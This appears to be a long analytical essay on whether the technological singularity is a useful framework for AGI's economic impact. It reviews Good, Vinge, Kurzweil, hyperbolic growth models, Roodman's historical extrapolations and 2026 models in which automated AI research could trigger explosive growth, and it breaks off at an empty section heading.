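# Is the technological singularity a useful framework for analysing AGI's economic impacts?

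## What a singularity means in economics

The technological singularity is the idea that self-accelerating machine intelligence will bring a break in human history. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed it between the 1950s and the 1990s. Economists took it up later and have mostly asked the narrower question of whether artificial intelligence could make output grow far faster than any economy has grown before. They usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, at comparable or lower cost. World output grows by two or three percent a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects forecasts that range from AI adding about a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth to total growth of 30 percent a year or more. In some theoretical models, output becomes infinite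 on a definite date.

Some of the disagreement is about what "singularity" means. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings and found that many writers combine several of them. Some meanings concern how fast technology advances, others how intelligent machines become, and others whether anyone can predict what comes next. A person can accept one meaning and reject the rest, so an economic argument that rests on "the singularity" is hard to assess until we know which meaning it uses.

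### Where the word comes from

*John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician, recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Ulam made the claim in a single sentence, without naming a cause, giving a date or mentioning intelligent machines.

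The statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause for a singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The argument has a gap, because each round of redesign might yield less than the one before. Yudkowsky (2007), in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction to explain that each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Even if this condition is met, the argument's conclusion is about what machines can do, not about economic output.

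In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, adopted Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence and concluded that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be a point where "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal technical progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

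The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word for a trend. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology grows "double exponentially", meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His main evidence was computer speed per dollar, which by his figures doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. On his account, the singularity is the part of the curve that looks vertical to unaided humans, although growth rates always stay finite. He also thought it was possible to say something sensible about what lies beyond it.

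Yudkowsky pointed out that these positions support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong ones. For example, someone who predicts the state of the world in 2099 by extending the trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is making the kind of forecast that Vinge thought impossible. They are also assuming that the smarter machines would not change the trend, which contradicts Good's argument.

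### From technology to output

To say anything about the economy, each of these claims needs a further step, and the step requires a few terms from growth economics.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year. A baker who buys flour for $2 and sells the loaf for $5 adds $3 to GDP. Economists usually measure how fast an economy expands by its GDP growth, adjusted for price changes. At 2 percent growth a year, output doubles in 35 years. At 20 percent it doubles in just under four years, and at 30 percent in about two years and eight months.

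The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If an economy earns $100 and $60 of it is pay, the labour share is 60 percent. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital such as buildings, machines and software. Economists use the two shares to estimate how much each input contributes to growth, because under competition a 1 percent rise in an input raises output by roughly 1 percent times that input's share. Suppose hours of work rise by 1 percent, capital by 3 percent and output by 2.8 percent. Extra labour accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the growth, and extra capital, taking its share as the other 40 percent, accounts for 1.2. The remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) gives the same figure, 1 percent a year,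 for average TFP growth in the United States between 2000 and 2014.

AI could raise growth through TFP, by speeding up invention, or through the inputs, by letting firms build more of something that does the work of labour. The size of either effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If an economy makes its output from equal parts of human labour and computing, and computing grows 10,000-fold while labour stays fixed, output grows about 2,550-fold with an elasticity of 2, 100-fold with an elasticity of 1, and slightly less than twofold with an elasticity of 0.5. In the last case, no amount of extra computing can push output past double its starting level, because labour remains essential.

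Semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, assumes that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so steady growth needs ever more research. A diminishing returns parameter, β, measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite estimates for the US economy which imply that once TFP has doubled, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes nearly nine times as much research. In this theory, growth has stayed roughly steady because the number of researchers kept rising. AI matters to the theory because it might supply researchers much faster than population growth does.

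### Three economic definitions

In the literal, mathematical sense, a singularity occurs when output or technology in a model reaches infinity at a finite date. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this finite-time singularity a Type II growth explosion. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of the theoretical literature, Trammell and Korinek distinguish it from a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. They also list two milder possibilities: a permanent rise in the growth rate, like the one the Industrial Revolution brought, and a fall in the growth rate.

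For the purpose of testing, Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when economic growth crosses 20 percent a year. Elsewhere in the same paper, he uses the word to mean the arrival of superintelligent computers that leave humans economically superfluous, and in another passage, unbounded growth. He is careful about the economics, so his shifting use of the word shows how easily its meanings are confused.

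Explosive growth, the third version, means growth about ten times recent rates. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold at 30 percent annual growth in world output. Erdil and Besiroglu tightened this by requiring output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Under their definition, a world economy that lost 40 percent of its output in a disaster and then grew by a third the next year would not qualify. Both thresholds are finite and somewhat arbitrary, and a statistical office could check whether either had been met.

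### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The difference between fast growth and a finite-time singularity comes down to one exponent. Let y be output (or technology) and suppose that

dy/dt = a·y^(1−β)

where a is a constant. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, a·y^(−β). If β is zero, the growth rate never changes, and growth is exponential. If β is positive, growth slows as the economy gets larger. If β is negative, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the curve is a hyperbola.

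A negative β is compatible with the evidence that ideas get harder to find, because the β in this equation measures the net effect of the whole feedback loop. It can be negative if progress generates additional research input fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research.

If y starts at 1, with initial growth g of 2 percent and β = −0.5, then y^β, which here is 1 divided by the square root of y, starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 every year. It reaches zero in year 100, when y becomes infinite. In general, the time until y becomes infinite is 1/(−β·g). Aghion and colleagues derive the same date in slightly different notation.

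| Year | Output at a steady 2% | Output on the hyperbola | Growth rate on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 4 | 4% |
| 75 | 4.5 | 16 | 8% |
| 90 | 6.0 | 100 | 20% |
| 93.3 | 6.5 | 225 | 30% |
| 99 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 200% |

Growth rises only from 2 percent to 4 in the first 50 years, a range that ordinary booms and catch-up growth also cover. It passes Nordhaus's threshold in year 90 and the explosive threshold about three years later. Output can become infinite within a century because each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 29.3 years, the second 20.7 and the third 14.6, and the infinite series of doublings takes exactly 100 years in total.

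The date of the singularity is very sensitive to β. At the same initial growth rate, it occurs in year 50 if β = −1, year 200 if β = −0.25, and year 1,000 if β = −0.05, and it never occurs if β = 0. An economist who knows only that β is within 0.05 of zero cannot distinguish a singularity in a thousand years from growth that gradually slows.

Some curves eventually outgrow every exponential but, unlike a hyperbola, stay finite at every date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dA/dt = A·log(A), where A is the capability of an AI system and the growth rate, log(A), rises without limit. Kurzweil's double exponential behaves this way, as does Nordhaus's own model. In Nordhaus's simulation, information capital improves by 10 percent a year and has an elasticity of substitution with labour of 1.25, and growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years but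 never becomes infinite. A forecast that growth will accelerate, even dramatically, therefore does not imply a finite-time singularity.

### How the claims come apart

Kurzweil's trend can hold without the economic claims coming true, as it did for several decades. According to Nordhaus, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014, yet US productivity growth was still about 1 percent at the end of that period. He writes that "the economy does not run on bits alone", since people also need food, energy and materials.

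An intelligence explosion need not produce explosive growth either. Aghion, Jones and Jones mention "singularities" that feature unbounded machine intelligence "and/or" unbounded economic growth, and one of their examples shows how the first can occur without the second. They divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and let an AI improve itself until its cognitive ability becomes infinite in finite time. If physical tasks are essential to production, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output becomes infinite only if the AI can also raise productivity at physical tasks without limit, so there is no output singularity if natural laws cap that productivity.

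People who expect similarly rapid AI progress can still disagree sharply about GDP growth. Yudkowsky has argued for an intelligence explosion for decades, yet *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes him as expecting growth of about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly kills everyone. The same paper takes its 30 percent growth scenario from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also expects very rapid AI progress.

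Explosive growth could also occur without an intelligence explosion, that is, without Good's feedback loop of machines designing better machines. Erdil and Besiroglu build a model in which technology does not improve at all once AI can substitute for human workers, and firms reinvest output in more digital workers. From hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they put the cost of one digital worker at about $15,000. At that price, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the economy saves about a fifth of its output. The result depends on the assumption that firms can expand labour and capital together without running short of anything else, such as land or energy, and Erdil and Besiroglu treat such shortages as a serious counterargument.

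An economy growing at a steady 25 percent has passed Nordhaus's threshold but has not reached explosive growth. An economy growing at a steady 30 percent or a little more has passed both thresholds, even though its growth is not accelerating and there is no date at which anything becomes infinite. A hyperbola must cross both thresholds before the date at which it becomes infinite, so in theory a finite-time singularity also meets the other two economic definitions. In practice, an economy could follow a hyperbola for centuries and leave it while growth was still at 4 percent.

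### What the infinity stands for

Almost nobody expects output to become infinite. Sandberg found few writers, if any, who thought it plausible, and Ord is not sure that anyone now working on these models believes it. In the worked example, the thirtieth doubling would have to take about eleven hours, and no economy can duplicate all its factories and power stations that quickly. Ord makes the more general point that if every cycle of a feedback loop takes some minimum time, growth can be faster than any exponential, but output cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

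Davidson lists infinite output in finite time among the objections to explosive growth, and some growth theorists, following Robert Solow, rule out any equation that produces it. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, because a simplified model can describe the present well without holding for all time. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run out of food, and biologists still use the exponential model even though it would eventually predict more bacteria than there are atoms. At the point where a growth model predicts infinite output, it has stopped describing the world and some force outside the equation has taken over. Ord proposes the fair standard that such a model should fit a substantial stretch of the growth path better than equally simple alternatives do.

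That answers the objection, but the equation doesn't show when it will stop holding. If the hyperbola in the table holds until year 93, output will have risen 225-fold, an unprecedented change for the economy. If it fails in year 50, output will have risen fourfold and growth will have peaked at 4 percent. The early data look the same in both cases, and the difference depends entirely on limits that the model omits.

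### Tests of usefulness

A framework can be worth using even if it is imprecise, or even false at the extremes. Four questions are a reasonable way to judge the singularity framework.

A definition of the singularity is useful only if it states the conditions that would cause one. Yudkowsky complained of versions that have no separate premises and conclusions, such as the one that defines the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest. Sandberg values formal models mainly because building one makes people state their assumptions. Unlike "ever accelerating progress", an elasticity of substitution above one or a net β below zero is a condition that economists can argue about and try to measure.

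**Does it make checkable predictions?** A useful concept of the singularity should imply something that an observer could see before the event and would not otherwise expect. Nordhaus's threshold does well because he derives a set of economic indicators from the model behind it. Vinge gave a window for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but his horizon does badly by design, because if all models fail after that point, no growth rate could count as evidence against it.

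The three economic singularities are about GDP growth, which is only one of the outcomes people care about. If output rose tenfold while the labour share fell from 60 percent to 3 percent, total pay would halve. AGI might also cut the labour share sharply while growth stayed at 3 percent, in which case none of the three singularities would occur.

A finance ministry setting pension rules, or a government deciding whether to tax capital more heavily, needs to know which choices hold up across the plausible paths and what evidence should change them. A model might help if it showed which limits would keep growth at 4 percent and what would have to change for growth to reach 20 percent. The date at which a model predicts infinite output does not provide this information, particularly when a modest change in β moves that date from year 100 to year 1,000.

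## Does long-run economic history point to a singularity?

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas humanity's earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Growth was far slower before 1800 than after, and over the very long run its rate has risen as the economy has become larger. A hyperbola has the same property, so several researchers have fitted one to past data and extended it forward, where it reaches infinity within decades. The date at which the best-known of these curves reaches infinity has already passed.

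### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is population and t is the year. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper's title gives the day as Friday, 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the choice of day was a joke (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026).

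In most species, crowding increases competition and slows population growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues justified their curve by arguing that people can communicate, so a larger population can cooperate more effectively against natural hazards and grow even faster.

When the day came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The formula gives about 5.5 billion for 1993, which is close to the true figure, and 27 billion for 2020, which is more than three times the true figure. It stayed accurate for three decades beyond its data, and a demographer in 1990 would have had good reason to trust it. Yet the growth rate of world population had peaked in 1968, some 25 years before the total visibly diverged from the formula.

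Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children. The 1960 paper had discussed that solution, which would require the average family to shrink to just over two children, and predicted that it would be extraordinarily difficult to arrange. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who had discussed the work with von Foerster, takes its lesson to be that extrapolation fails in systems that adapt.

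### How people and ideas fed each other

The economist Michael Kremer set out a fuller mechanism in 1993. For most of history, populations grew when food supplies did, which kept incomes near subsistence. A better plough therefore let a region support more people but left each of them about as poor as before. More people had more ideas, and because any number of farmers can copy a plough's design, a good idea raised output wherever it spread. The additional output fed more people, who in turn had more ideas.

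Let output be A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population and land is fixed. If income per person stays at subsistence, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 1/(1−α) percent more people, or 3 percent if α is two thirds. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology grows at a rate s·P, where s is a constant. Population therefore grows at a rate s·P/(1−α), which is proportional to its size. This is the hyperbola of the previous section with β = −1. Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that Kremer found the growth rate rose slightly more than in proportion to population up to 1960.

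*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses a numerical example to show how improving technology can make growth faster than exponential. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology stayed fixed, output would grow exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8.

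The demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries grow richer, broke this loop. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Extra output now raised incomes instead of population, so it no longer added researchers. In Kremer's equation, if P stops rising, technology grows at the constant rate s·P, and growth becomes exponential instead of hyperbolic. Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder where Roodman also did his work, uses this break to explain both the acceleration of the past 10,000 years and the steady growth of the richest economies over the past 150 years.

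The simple equation still predicts faster technological progress than has occurred. World population has risen from 3 billion to more than 8 billion since 1960, so the equation implies that technology should be advancing nearly three times as fast, but it is not. Semi-endogenous theory, in which ideas get harder to find, fits better.

AI could restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labour as probably the only major input that an economy cannot now expand through spending. If money could buy computers that do research, higher output would again lead to more research effort. Whether growth would then accelerate depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

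This repair is the best reason to take the historical argument seriously, but it also weakens the extrapolations. The fitted curves describe an economy in which more food led to a larger population over decades. An AI economy would instead turn income into chips and power stations. Medieval population figures contain no information about how fast that would happen or when machines will be able to do research.

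### A date with a margin of error

Roodman produced the most careful extrapolation. He fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and included random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention could shift the whole later path. In his preferred version, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side of that date. The estimated probability that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10^69.

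That tiny number and the margin of 16 years are valid only if the model is right. The date also moves a good deal when the data change.

| Data used in the fit | Median explosion year |
|---|---|
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with early figures lowered | 2050 |
| The same, with early figures raised | 2043 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, figures every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
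| World output since 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output series, stopped in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

The 2022 date, from the fit to De Long's series, has already passed. A fit to the preferred series using data up to 2000 puts the explosion in 2031, 31 years after the data end. Extending the data to 2019 moves the date to 2047, which is 16 years later than the first estimate and still 28 years after the data end.

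The curve also implies a growth rate for today. By the formula in the previous section, output becomes infinite in 1/(−β·g) years, and Roodman's exponent corresponds to β = −0.55. If output were following a smooth curve that ends in 2047, it would have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and would be growing at almost 9 percent in 2026. Even if the curve ended in 2063, at the late edge of his range, output would now be growing at about 5 percent. By Roodman's figures, world output grew at less than 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. Random shocks could account for a few slow years, but growth has lagged behind the model's predictions for decades.

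Roodman reports several ways the model fails. When he fitted it only to data before 1820, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predicted range, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. Every observation since 1990 has been low relative to the model's predictions. The model does far worse with income per person. In the median simulation, it becomes infinite by 6600 BCE.

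### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

A jump to a new exponential path could explain why growth was too fast in the nineteenth century and too steady afterwards. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a history of this kind, in which output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era. In his account, growth is exponential within each era, and the acceleration comes from the switches between them.

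Hanson also projected the next growth mode and suggested a doubling time measured in days. The projection rests on two earlier transitions, which are too few to estimate the size of a third, let alone its timing. On the rounded figures above, the switch to farming sped growth up about 280-fold and the switch to industry 60-fold. Applying those factors to a 15-year doubling time gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months.

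Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the ancient data are good enough to favour the smooth curve over a few separate jumps. Roodman's error ranges for population are 25 percent either way in 1700, 75 percent in the year 1 and 100 percent in 10,000 BCE. He also had to fill gaps in the income figures before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population, which makes his series look smoother than the actual history. Because of this assumption, the series shows income per person dipping after the Black Death, although historians think that European incomes rose.

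Roodman's check on the early figures, which moved the date only to 2050 or 2043, does not fully answer this objection. He raised or lowered all the early estimates together, which tests for a consistent bias but not for whether the estimates make a sudden jump look like a gradual rise.

Garfinkel mainly tested, and rejected, the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Roodman also replied that any exponent above zero leads to a singularity. This is true mathematically, but if the exponent is close to zero, the singularity could be many centuries away, so knowing only that the exponent is positive doesn't help forecasters much. Holden Karnofsky, who relied on the accelerating pattern in his own writing about AI, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)" in *A note on historical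 economic growth*, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

The same question came up in a dispute over the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. According to *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad finds little evidence that AI will rapidly become much smarter than people and identifies several factors that could slow its progress. Defenders of explosive growth objected that acceleration had been the norm for most of human history, and mentioned China's 10 percent annual growth in the 2000s. Thorstad's side replied that the paper was about machine intelligence, not GDP, and that the objection confused growth that keeps accelerating with growth that has moved to a higher level.

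The distinction is sound, and China is a case of the second kind, a poor country that grew quickly while it caught up with richer ones. But the distinction weakens forecasts of a finite-time singularity more than forecasts of explosive growth, which a single jump could fulfil.

### The steady trend since 1820

US income per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and growth in the richest economies has stayed near 2 percent for 150 years. Railways, electricity and computers all arrived in that time without permanently raising the trend. Many economists consider this the natural baseline because it covers the period with the best data and with institutions most like today's.

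Roodman replies that a century or two is a short sample. He argues that standard growth theory easily explains acceleration, but produces steady growth only when the modeller assumes that some input, usually technology, grows steadily. The recent trend may therefore be a pause, and there have been longer ones. In the estimates he uses, world income per person fell from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in the year 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. Someone in the year 1000 who expected the previous millennium's stagnation to continue would have been wrong.

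The reply has some force, but 200 years is a short sample only in calendar time. World output doubled between 15 and 16 times from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and more than six of those doublings came after 1820. In a model where growth depends on the size of the economy, the modern period therefore supplies about two fifths of the relevant evidence, and by far the best-measured part. Growth at the frontier did not accelerate during that period, even though output rose a hundredfold. The demographic transition offers a good explanation for this. "Pause" is a misleading word because higher output stopped leading to faster population growth, and the feedback loop between them will not resume on its own.

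### Possibility without a date

On either reading of the past, the world economy's growth rate has at least once risen to dozens of times its previous level. This defeats the argument that explosive growth is impossible because nobody alive has seen it, but it does not show that another such change is due.

Even a forecaster with a perfect model would struggle to date a singularity. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a feedback loop in which improvements arrive at random and each one makes the next arrive sooner. They prove that uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to that time, so a forecast of "ten years, give or take five" would eventually become "one year, give or take six months". This result assumes that the forecaster knows the strength of the feedback exactly. If the strength is uncertain and might be close to zero,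 the average waiting time in their model is infinite, even though a singularity is certain for any positive strength.

The direction is also uncertain. When Roodman added natural resources to a version of his model, the economy took off as before, used up the resources and collapsed. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could turn sharply upwards or downwards. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion, but he bases this on progress in computing, since the 12,000 years of output estimates provide no evidence for or against it.

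## When automated research makes growth explode

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists have restated his claim as an inequality that may or may not hold. Growth keeps accelerating only if the research that machines add outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

### From automated factories to automated research

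*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* treats AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. It begins with a model in which machines do a share α of all tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Income per person then grows at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of technology, because better technology raises output and part of the extra output becomes more machines. If g is 1 percent a year, income grows by 1.7 percent a year when machines do 40 percent of tasks and by 5 percent when they do 80 percent. In this model α is also capital's share of income, so growth and the capital share should both have risen as machines took over more tasks, but neither rose for most of the twentieth century.

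Aghion, Jones and Jones then considered what happens when machines do every task in making goods. Output becomes A·K, technology times capital, and its growth rate is sA − δ + g, where s is the share of output saved, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and g is the growth rate of technology. Suppose A starts at 0.35, s is 20 percent, δ is 5 percent and g is 1 percent a year. Growth starts at 3 percent, reaches 10 percent after 70 years and 24 percent after 139. This is a Type I explosion, because output stays finite at every date.

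Output can become infinite in finite time if machines also do the research. A 1 percent increase in research capital eventually raises technology by 1/β percent. Some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output further, and the total gain in capital is 1/((1−α)β) percent. If this exceeds 1 percent, each round of investment leads to a larger one, and the model has a finite-time singularity. This can happen even if machines do only a share f of the research. If the elasticity between tasks is still one, the condition is then f/((1−α)β) > 1.

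For the US economy as a whole, a common estimate of β is 3.1. With a labour share of 0.6, the left-hand side is 1/(0.6 × 3.1), or 0.54, even if machines do all the research. Automating ordinary research would therefore speed up growth without making it explode. An explosion would require a technology that is much easier to improve than the economy's general productivity.

### The 2026 condition

Computer chips and AI software are the obvious candidates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a model in which research in one field raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output finances more research. They use "explosive" to mean growth that keeps accelerating, whether or not it reaches 30 percent a year. Growth is explosive in this sense if

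f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- f_Y is the share of the work of producing goods and services that AI does.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares that AI does of research on software, on hardware and on everything else.
- β_S, β_H and β_A are the diminishing returns parameters for those three kinds of research.
- α is capital's share of income, so 1−α is the labour share.

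To see where the terms come from, suppose the AI workforce grows by 1 percent. Software research then grows by f_S percent, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S percent more efficient. Chips likewise improve by f_H/β_H percent. Other research raises TFP by f_A/β_A percent, and reinvestment multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1−α). AI's work in production adds f_Y percent to output once capital has adjusted.

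Better software and better chips enlarge the AI workforce directly, and extra output enlarges it by paying for more chips. If the four gains add up to more than 1 percent, the original increase has produced a bigger one, and growth accelerates. If they add up to less, each increase is smaller than the one before.

In Davidson and colleagues' calibration, once a technology has doubled in performance, keeping up the same percentage growth takes twice as much research in software (β_S = 1), 15 percent more in hardware (β_H = 0.2) and almost nine times as much in the rest of the economy (β_A = 3.1). The calibration sets the labour share at 0.6.

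| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Sum of the terms | Share needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.54f | about 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | 6f | about 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | 100% |
| Other research only | 0.54f | no share is enough |

Hardware accounts for five of the 7.54 units in the top row, so the low threshold depends mostly on chips staying easy to improve. AI would have to do 20 percent of the tasks everywhere if β_H were 0.4, and 28 percent if it were 1.

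The 13 percent condition seems low, since machines have taken over far more than that share of the work people did in 1820, and growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2 percent. But the condition assumes an elasticity of one between tasks, which means that an automated task keeps the same share of spending however cheap it becomes. Farming's share of GDP instead fell as its productivity rose. When the elasticity is below one, unautomated tasks hold back growth, though Davidson and colleagues find that this does not overturn their result if automation spreads fast enough.

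### A singularity in six years

In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in each of the other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. By the formula, software contributes 1 to the sum, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and other research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Fully automating software research brings the economy exactly to the threshold of 1, and small amounts of automation elsewhere push it over.

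The simulation assumes this automation and does not forecast it. The result also depends on how fast AI was already improving, because Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to recent trends. A hyperbola reaches its singularity after 1/(−β·g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With a net β of −0.15, a quantity that starts out growing at 2 percent a year becomes infinite after 333 years, while one that starts out tripling every year, a continuous growth rate of 110 percent, takes six. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use threefold annual growth as their estimate of recent progress in AI software efficiency.

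An AI-driven model can put the explosion years away, rather than decades away as Roodman's curve does, because it starts from the growth of computing instead of the growth of world output. Its forecast therefore depends on whether the recent pace of computing progress can continue.

### How hard is software to improve?

People who expect an intelligence explosion soon focus on software, because AI companies could improve it without waiting for new chip factories. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows when this progress would accelerate. In semi-endogenous theory, technology A improves at a rate proportional to L^λ·A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. If AI does all the research, L is the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency, which is A itself. With computing fixed, A then improves at a rate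 proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to software research. A value above one means AI could sustain an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected estimates from several fields. If λ is 1, β_S is one divided by the returns.

| Field | Returns to software research (range) | Implied β_S | Share of software research AI must do, with no automation elsewhere |
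|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.20 | 100% is not enough |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 0.93 | 93% |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 0.83 | 83% |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.79 | 79% |
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.53 | 53% |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. A β_S of 1 is a fair central guess, but it is also the value at which the answer changes. The economy-wide threshold is much less sensitive to the choice of estimate. It falls only from 14 percent with the chess estimate to 12 percent with the language-model estimate, because hardware accounts for most of the sum.

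The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about how fast AI software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of annual efficiency gains, including 1.5-fold for small-scale pretraining, 2.5-fold for the largest-scale pretraining and tenfold for all stages of development. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. If research effort triples every year, as they assume, these three gains imply β_S values of 2.7, 1.2 and 0.48, respectively.

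It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from research that an AI could do alone. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public model designs and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Some of the data gains came from filtering, which AI might do well. Others came from broader collections of internet text, and research can't repeat those gains once the text has been collected. An estimate of β_S that counts them as software progress makes the loop look stronger than it would be with a fixed supply of text.

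### Experiments and computing power

AI research depends on experiments as well as ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would have plenty of ideas but wait a long time to test them. Economists have tried to use changes in relative prices to measure how easily research labour can replace experimental computing, but the results were inconclusive.

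Hardware research faces a stricter version of this limit. The β_H of 0.2 describes chip researchers who had laboratories, test wafers and new factories. An AI that designs chips a thousand times faster still has to wait for someone to make and test them. The 20 percent threshold for hardware alone therefore applies only if physical work does not delay the rest of the research.

Some software improvements also need larger training runs to have much effect. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10 percent of computing in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further software research doesn't raise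 capability until the company gets more chips.

Davidson accepts that this weakens the loop but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, a period in which the scale of training changes little, so their figures would include little of the benefit of scale. Only the companies can check this guess, and he asks them to publish the data.

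More computing power would relieve all these shortages, and the economic part of the 2026 condition assumes that higher output pays for it. But local opposition can hinder data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### Better researchers or more of them

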